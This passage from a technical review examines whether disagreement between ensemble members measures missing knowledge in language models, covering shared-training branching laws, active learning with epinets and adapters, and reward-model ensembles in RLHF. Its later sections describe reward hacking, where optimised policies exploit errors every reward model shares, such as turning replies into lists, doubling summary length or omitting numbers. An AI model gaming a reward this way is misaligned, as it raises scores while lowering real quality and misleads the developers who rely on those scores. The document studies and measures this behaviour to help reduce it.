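| Pythia | 405 million | MPT-30B | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide, C4 | 598 million | OLMo-7B | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 14 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | Delphi 25B | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Disagreement did better than entropy in all four families, but only in the larger models. This is some of the best evidence that disagreement contains information about missing knowledge that a single model's total uncertainty doesn't. In the byte-level models, however, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

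Two features of the test favour disagreement as a measure. First, the average divergence $e(x)$ is the sum of a spread term and the pool's remaining error, so some of the correlation is built in. Second, one member of each pair in the Qwen test belongs to the same generation as the stronger model. If that member and the stronger model make similar predictions, the gap between the two members will resemble the Qwen3 model's gap from the reference, which could help explain why that $R^2$ is so high.

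A stronger model used as the reference can also share the ensemble's mistakes. Suppose the true probability of a word is 0.9, the reference gives it 0.6, and two ensemble members give it 0.55 and 0.65. Their spread is 0.005 nats. This is nearly all of their error measured against the reference, but only about 2% of their true error, which averages 0.23 nats. Delphi 25B comes from the same family as the models it is used to evaluate, so shared mistakes are likely. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the share of the error that shows up as spread depends on the reference.

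The results can't be compared directly with the 13% that Gleave and Irving found, because their test used rank correlations on human preferences and the newer one used next-token prediction. An experiment comparing fine-tuned ensembles with and without separate pretraining would be needed to show how much of the difference comes from pretraining.

### The effect of a shared training history

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues came closest to such an experiment by varying how much training the members had in common. They trained byte-level models of six sizes, from 0.8 million to 170 million parameters (not counting embeddings). In a method they called late branching, they copied a partly trained model at a chosen point and trained both versions on the same remaining text in different orders, updating all the weights. They then compared the spread between these two models with the spread between two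 models trained separately from the start.

Let $b$ be the amount of training before the split and $T$ the total. The share of the spread that the pair loses is approximately

$$\text{lost share} \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Sharing half of the training gives $0.857 \times 0.5^{0.445} = 0.857 \times 0.735 = 0.63$, so the pair loses about 63% of the spread that separate training would have produced. The table compares the law, which comes from the recent web text, with ranges measured on a set of educational web pages, so the two columns need not match exactly.

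| Training in common | Spread kept, by the law | Spread kept, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 90–104% |
| 2.5% | 83% | 83–97% |
| 12.5% | 66% | 66–72% |
| 50% | 37% | Not tested |
| 62.5% | 30% | 25–38% |
| 90% | 18% | Not tested |

In the first row, models that split after 0.5% of training share their initial weights and differ only in the order of their data, but they disagree almost as much as fully separate models. Changing the data order as well as the initial weights added only about 4% to the spread. Either source of randomness therefore seems to be enough on its own to make models diverse if it acts early, but a fine-tuning ensemble introduces its randomness at the end of training.

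The result supports Gleave and Irving's explanation because the experiment varied the shared history directly while keeping the models' architecture and total training the same. The result also extends to adapters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the models that had completed 62.5% of training and trained two LoRA adapters on the remaining text. The adapter pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of pairs in which all the weights continued to train. On the educational text, the adapter pairs had 9% to 18% of the spread of separate models. Raising the rank to half the model's width lowered the adapters' loss, but their spread was still less than half that of the pairs in which all the weights trained.

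As a rough illustration of the combined effect, suppose separately pretrained models reveal 10% of their error. Copies that share 62.5% of their training would then reveal about 3%, and LoRA adapters on one copy between 1% and 2%. These figures assume the same average error in all three cases, but the adapters' loss was somewhat higher than that of the fully trained models, so the share they reveal would be even lower.

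Mühlematter and colleagues found the opposite for images, where adapters were more diverse than fully fine-tuned copies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reply that they compared adapters with separately pretrained models. That doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because they also found less spread in adapters than in fully trained copies of the same model. The difference may come from the task or the training settings. Their adapters used a different optimiser and a fresh start, and they did not tune the learning rate for each size.

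Rewarding disagreement did not repair the loss of diversity. In four sizes of byte-level model, the reward raised the spread of late-branching pairs by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the members' average loss rose by nearly as much as the spread, and in one case by more, so the pooled prediction hardly improved. The extra disagreement came mostly from new errors that the reward introduced. The same could happen with other methods that push ensemble members apart, so a higher disagreement score isn't enough to show that they work.

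There are several reasons not to apply the branching law directly to a fine-tuned model:

- **The law fails at the extreme.** Models that share all their training are identical and must have zero spread, but the formula still leaves 14%. Fine-tuning usually comes after the overwhelming majority of training, so it falls in the range where the law is least reliable.
- **The models were tiny.** After 62.5% shared training, the fully trained pairs kept 25% of the spread at 2.7 million parameters and 38% at 170 million. Larger models might lose less diversity than the law predicts.
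- **There were few runs.** Each size had one parent model and one separate model for comparison, so the measurements don't show how much the result varies between training runs.
- **The branches learned nothing new in kind.** They continued with the same sort of text, whereas fine-tuning often teaches a new task. On Circuit Logic, where most of the skill comes from fine-tuning, separate adapters might reveal more of the relevant error.
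- **The test measured next-token loss.** Much of that loss concerns wording, and a model can be uncertain about the next word without being uncertain about the answer.

The first three limits affect the exact percentages more than the direction. The last two leave open how much disagreement fine-tuned models lose on the questions their users care about. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also used only ensembles of separately pretrained models to test whether disagreement locates errors. LoRA ensembles might disagree much less but still rank inputs about as well.

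### Does disagreement fall as fine-tuning data grow?

If disagreement measures missing knowledge, it should fall as a model learns from more examples. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measures how disagreement changes with the amount of training data, using Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, Markov chain Monte Carlo and other methods. For simple models in which the data eventually determine every weight, theory predicts that epistemic uncertainty falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is now the number of training examples. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition. In image classifiers, disagreement still followed power laws in most experiments, but the exponents varied unpredictably with the network and the training settings. Disagreement rose with more data when the networks were trained with an optimiser that favours flat regions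 of the loss.

They also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. They trained on between 5% and 90% of the possible problems and measured uncertainty with dropout. Disagreement again followed a clear power law, though this became evident only after very long training.

Fine-tuning gave a different result. Rosso and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to Phi-2, a pretrained language model from Microsoft, using growing subsets of the ARC science questions and of a dataset of Quora question pairs. Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty all stayed flat as the subsets grew. They argue that the model had seen so much text in pretraining that the small fine-tuning sets hardly affected its uncertainty.

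That may be right for ARC, where larger models often know most of the answers before fine-tuning. But it can't be a general rule, because accuracy on Winogrande rose substantially when Samplawski and colleagues added fine-tuning data.

The Laplace approximation could also have caused the flat curves. If Phi-2 was already very confident on its training questions, those questions would have added too little curvature to outweigh the prior, as probably happened to Laplace-LoRA on the ARC datasets in Bayesian Adaptation Gym. Rosso and colleagues show with a small network on a toy problem that disagreement begins to fall as $1/N$ only after the data outweigh the prior. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether the model's error fell as the training set grew, but the curves show only the three uncertainty measures. The flat disagreement is a failure of the estimate only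 if the error fell.

The two groups disagree about what such curves measure. Rosso and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, so they treat a power law in disagreement as a power law in epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues respond that such laws describe only the part of epistemic uncertainty that appears as disagreement. Their reading is more convincing, because mutual information can't include an error that all the models share.

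In Rosso and colleagues' experiments, the effect of model size on disagreement depended on both the method and the type of image network. In one type, disagreement rose with size under a variational method and stayed roughly flat under dropout. In another, disagreement under dropout fell with size, with exponents below 0.2. A method that samples more varied weights can produce higher uncertainty estimates for the same data, so a rise or fall in disagreement is evidence of a change in epistemic uncertainty only if an independent measure of error supports it.

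## Tests in use: choosing data and optimising against reward models

An inaccurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty can still be useful if it leads to better decisions. Researchers have mainly tested this on decisions about which examples to label next and how far to trust a reward model while training another model to score well on it.

### Choosing which examples to label

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 unlabelled scans and can pay a radiologist to label a few hundred. Active learning alternates between training and labelling, so that the current model helps to choose the next labels. Samplawski and colleagues used this loop:

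1. Label 10 questions picked at random from the pool.
2. Fine-tune a new adapter on everything labelled so far.
3. Draw 1,000 unlabelled questions at random and give each one a score.
4. Label the 10 questions with the highest scores and go back to step 2.

The score can be the entropy of the averaged prediction, or disagreement, which should steer the loop away from badly blurred scans.

Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, tried this on BERT, an early language model with just over 100 million parameters. They replaced the ensemble with an epinet, a small network attached to BERT's last hidden layer. For a question $x$ with hidden features $\phi(x)$, the output is

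$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \bigl[h(\phi(x),z) + \lambda\,h^P(\phi(x),z)\bigr]^\top z$$

where $\mu(x)$ is BERT's ordinary output and $z$ is a vector of random numbers. Each draw of $z$ plays the part of one ensemble member. The network $h^P$ has random weights that never change, so at first the predictions vary with $z$. Since the correct label is the same for every $z$, the trainable network $h$ learns to cancel this variation on examples like those in the training data. On other examples, some of it remains. BERT runs only once per question, and only the small epinet runs again for each draw.

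On eight classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark, Osband and colleagues looked at 40 random examples at every training step and trained an epinet on the four where its draws varied most. On average, the epinet needed half as many labels to match an ordinary BERT model trained on the full dataset. It did much worse with randomly chosen examples, so its architecture alone doesn't explain the gain. Choosing examples by entropy did not always match the ordinary model's performance, even with all the labels available. Choosing by disagreement also saved labels for ensembles and dropout, but these methods needed much more computation.

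Part of the gain may come from changing how often the model trains on each example, since the procedure can select examples whose labels it already has. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the epinet ended up more accurate than the ordinary model trained on every label, which a better choice of labels can't explain.

Samplawski and colleagues applied the idea to Bayesian adapters, running their selection loop on SymbolicRegressionQA with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They chose examples by disagreement for the Bayesian methods and ensembles, and by entropy for the point estimates, which use a single fixed adapter. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by ensembles and Training-Free Bayesianization. BLoB was far better calibrated than Monte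 Carlo dropout on the standard tests, but did only about as well here. The researchers suspect that Laplace-LoRA failed because a few dozen examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

These results are weaker evidence for choosing questions by disagreement than they look. Each adapter trained for 1,000 steps on four questions at a time, so the first 10 questions came up about 400 times each, and even a set of 100 would repeat 40 times. This much repetition makes an ordinary adapter extremely overconfident, and a Bayesian method would probably have a lower NLL whichever questions it trained on. The experiment also lacks Osband and colleagues' control of running each method on randomly chosen questions. A cleaner test would train the same kind of adapter on questions chosen by disagreement, by entropy and at random.

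### Why active learning failed on human preferences

Gleave and Irving found no benefit from active learning when they trained reward models. They suspected that their ensemble's members were too similar because they started from the same pretrained model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the ensembles of Osband and colleagues all started from BERT and still reduced the number of labels needed. Looser selection doesn't explain the result either, since Gleave and Irving kept the best of 16 candidates, while Osband and colleagues kept the best four of 40.

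Noisy labels are a more likely cause. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual agreement between human annotators on such comparisons at 60% to 75%. A yes/no label provides at most 0.71 bits of information if it is right 95% of the time, and at most 0.19 bits if it is right 75% of the time. The model therefore learns little even from a well-chosen comparison. In SymbolicRegressionQA, by contrast, every plot has exactly one correct formula.

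The experiments also covered different stages of learning. Gleave and Irving stopped after labelling less than 5% of their pool, when most of the remaining comparisons may still have been informative. Osband and colleagues measured how many labels a model needed to match one trained on a full dataset. By that stage, many of the remaining examples probably repeat what the model has already learned, so it matters more which ones are chosen.

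Gleave and Irving pointed out that their method could only choose from existing pairs of summaries, and that newly written pairs might be more informative. Later experiments on reward models support this. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), a language model wrote new pairs of responses as the feedback came in, and uncertainty estimates guided which pairs raters saw. This approach reached high performance with far fewer comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) used an epinet to choose the responses expected to be most informative, and also kept updating the models during data collection. It reports that each change very greatly reduced the data needed. Active learning can therefore work with human preferences, at least when the method can choose among fresh responses.

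### How optimisation favours a reward model's errors

Developers use a reward model to improve another model, called the policy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change to increase

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy before this training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it.

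Selecting responses for high reward-model scores favours both good responses and those the model overrates. Suppose that quality and the reward model's error vary independently across responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how the response selected by best-of-64 sampling compares, on average, with a random one.

| Score used | Quality of the chosen response | Error in its score |
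|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Average of five, with independent errors | 2.14 | 0.43 |
| Average of five, with half of the error variance shared | 1.85 | 1.11 |

With one model, half of the apparent improvement is error. Averaging five models removes most of this error if their errors are independent. In the last row, 1.11 of error remains, and all five models share 0.93 of it, which their disagreement can't reveal.

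Quality still rises with $n$ in this example. Reinforcement learning, however, can move the policy towards kinds of responses that the human comparisons never covered, where the reward model's errors may be much larger. Quality can then fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

Averaging the members' scores cancels the errors they don't share, but it doesn't use their disagreement. A penalised score does, because it subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. Comparing it with the plain average therefore tests whether disagreement works as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

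### Different pretraining compared with different fine-tuning

*Helping or Herding?* reports the most thorough test of these ensembles on human preferences. Researchers at Google pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with five seeds, giving 25 reward models for every size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a news article.

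Raw scores don't reliably show how much reward models disagree, because a model's predicted preference depends only on the difference between its scores for two responses. One ensemble member could score every response to a prompt five points higher than another does and still agree with it on every comparison. The researchers therefore added a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

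The reward models looked interchangeable on familiar data, where the 25 largest agreed with the human choice on an average of 71.4% of summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged once the researchers used them to select summaries. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average improvement over a single random summary was 2.21 points by its own scores, 1.96 by those of other models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 by those of models with different pretraining. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two with different pretraining.

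The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared one pretrained model, while each member of a pretraining ensemble had its own. The researchers selected the response with the highest average score from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The table shows how often a larger reward model, T5-XXL, preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy.

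| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
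| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Different pretraining helped in every row. This is direct evidence, from fine-tuned models on a realistic task, for the explanation Gleave and Irving proposed. But the gains are modest. On summaries, increasing a single model's size from 220 to 770 million parameters improved it by almost 11 points, more than any ensemble did.

Penalising disagreement between ensemble members added little to averaging their scores. For the largest pretraining ensemble on summaries, the plain average gave a win rate of 90.0%, compared with 89.5% when the standard deviation of the members' scores was subtracted and 88.3% when the lowest score was used. On assistant replies, subtracting the standard deviation lowered the win rate from 81.6% to 79.7%. It helped slightly with the smallest models on summaries. Most of the ensembles' benefit therefore came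 from averaging out errors, and these results provide little evidence that members disagreed more on the responses the ensemble overrated.

Reinforcement learning optimised more strongly against the reward models. The table shows the judge's average score for summaries after training with a $\beta$ of 0.01, the weakest penalty the researchers tried. The reward was again the average of the ensemble members' scores.

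| Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, all three policies had scored about −0.4 under a $\beta$ of 0.1, so weakening the penalty made the summaries worse in every case, although the pretraining ensemble limited the decline. With the largest reward models, the two ensembles were equally good by this measure, but the pretraining ensemble scored higher when the researchers used the members' median score (2.43 compared with 2.21).

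The judge, T5-XXL, had been trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. It also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than T5-XXL's had.

### Errors that every member shares

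The researchers found several unusual patterns in the trained policies' outputs that even pretraining ensembles had encouraged. In the human data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimisation greatly exaggerated both.

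With training for factual consistency, by contrast, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them harder to fault. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded this strategy, and neither kind of ensemble helped much on that task.

These cases show the practical effects of the error described in the theory of ensembles, which disagreement cannot reveal because all the members share it. The researchers suggest that optimisation moves responses far from the training data, to regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same problem with Monte Carlo dropout and epinets, because neither measures how far an input is from the training data. An epinet can therefore be good at choosing which examples to label and still miss the errors that a policy learns to exploit.

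### A more favourable result with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models on those labels, most often with 44 million parameters. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five members that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They compared the plain average and the lowest score with a score that subtracts a multiple of the variance:

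$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

where $R_i$ is the score from member $i$ and $k$ is the number of members.

With noisy labels and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, optimising against the plain average eventually led to overoptimisation, but using the lowest score or the variance penalty did not. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over single models. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation with a small $\beta$ of 0.01. A single model needed a $\beta$ of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

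Disagreement was a useful warning here. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their average, but only by about 20% when the reward included the penalty. Optimising the average moved the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed, and avoiding those responses improved gold scores.

The results probably differ from those of *Helping or Herding?* mainly because the preferences came from a different source. The gold model both labelled the data and judged the results, so the only errors that counted were the small models' failures to imitate it. If the gold model overrated lists, a policy that wrote nothing but lists would have scored well. Randomly flipped labels also don't consistently favour any kind of response, while human raters have weak tendencies that every reward model can pick up and exaggerate. The simulation therefore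 contained more of the error that ensembles can reveal and less of the error that their members share.

Coste and colleagues also optimised much harder in their sampling experiments. Best-of-12,500 sampling moves the policy's output by about 8.4 nats of KL divergence, compared with at most 3.2 for best-of-64. A disagreement penalty may help only when optimisation is that strong. But in *Helping or Herding?*, the penalty did not help consistently in reinforcement learning either, so the strength of sampling can't fully explain the different results.

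*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) repeated the simulation with a simpler ensemble, a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three output layers. This ensemble did about as well as three separate reward models and used much less computation. Output layers on a shared model can't differ much, so the result suggests that overoptimisation is unusually easy to reduce in this kind of simulation.

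### Newer ways to penalise uncertainty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average, the lowest score and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. They imagine an opponent who can shift weight towards the lower scores but pays a price for every departure from the original distribution. The resulting cautious reward is

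$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

A large $\beta$ weakens the opponent and gives the average score, while a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are Gaussian, the formula becomes the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

Suppose four reward models score a response 2 and a fifth scores it −1. The average is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
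|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

The final value of the variance penalty is far below the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles.

They also suggest using the same $\beta$ as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, so that developers wouldn't have to tune $\lambda$. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, $\lambda$ would be 50. Coste and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.1, 500 times smaller, in one experiment with that KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues allow the two constants to differ and suggest that a tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances, so the theory doesn't yet settle how strong the penalty should be. If all five models wrongly give a response a score of 2, every version of the formula returns 2 because the models don't disagree.

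Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the penalty for leaving the starting policy by the variance of the reward, so the policy must stay closer to its starting point where the reward models disagree. In a simulated choice between three responses, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%.

They then trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary reinforcement learning and 80 with the new penalty, using ten reward models that differed only in their training runs. Scores from a separate reward model, which served as the true standard, varied less from run to run with the new penalty. Some of this stability may come from the penalised policies changing less. The theory behind the method also assumes that the reward models' errors are independent and average zero, which rules out the shared preference for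 lists.

Held-out human labels can reveal some errors that models share. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an uncertainty interval from a model's errors on held-out data. If the reward model often overrates a certain kind of response in that data, the intervals can widen even without disagreement between models. The method then gives unreliable rewards less influence in GRPO training, and it reduced reward hacking on three preference datasets. However, the usual guarantee for conformal prediction requires new inputs to resemble the held-out ones, and optimisation changes the responses.

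*RewardUQ* compared four methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty: several small output networks, LoRA ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a Laplace approximation for a linear output layer. No method was best in every setting. The choice of starting model often mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The comparison used held-out human preferences and did not train any policies, so it can't show which method best resists optimisation.

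The Laplace approximation in that comparison comes close to measuring distance from the data, which *Helping or Herding?* had recommended. As with Laplace-LoRA, uncertainty stays high where the data don't determine the weights, without relying on disagreement between models. Here, this applies to features that never differed between the two responses in a training comparison.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea during reinforcement learning, penalising responses whose internal features are far from those of the starting policy's responses. This penalty could catch summaries that are twice as long as usual, even if every reward model scores them highly. It would be less likely to catch the lists, because 8% of the replies in the human data were already lists, so a single one is not unusual. The problem appears only across many replies, so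 detecting it requires comparing the policy's whole output with the original data.
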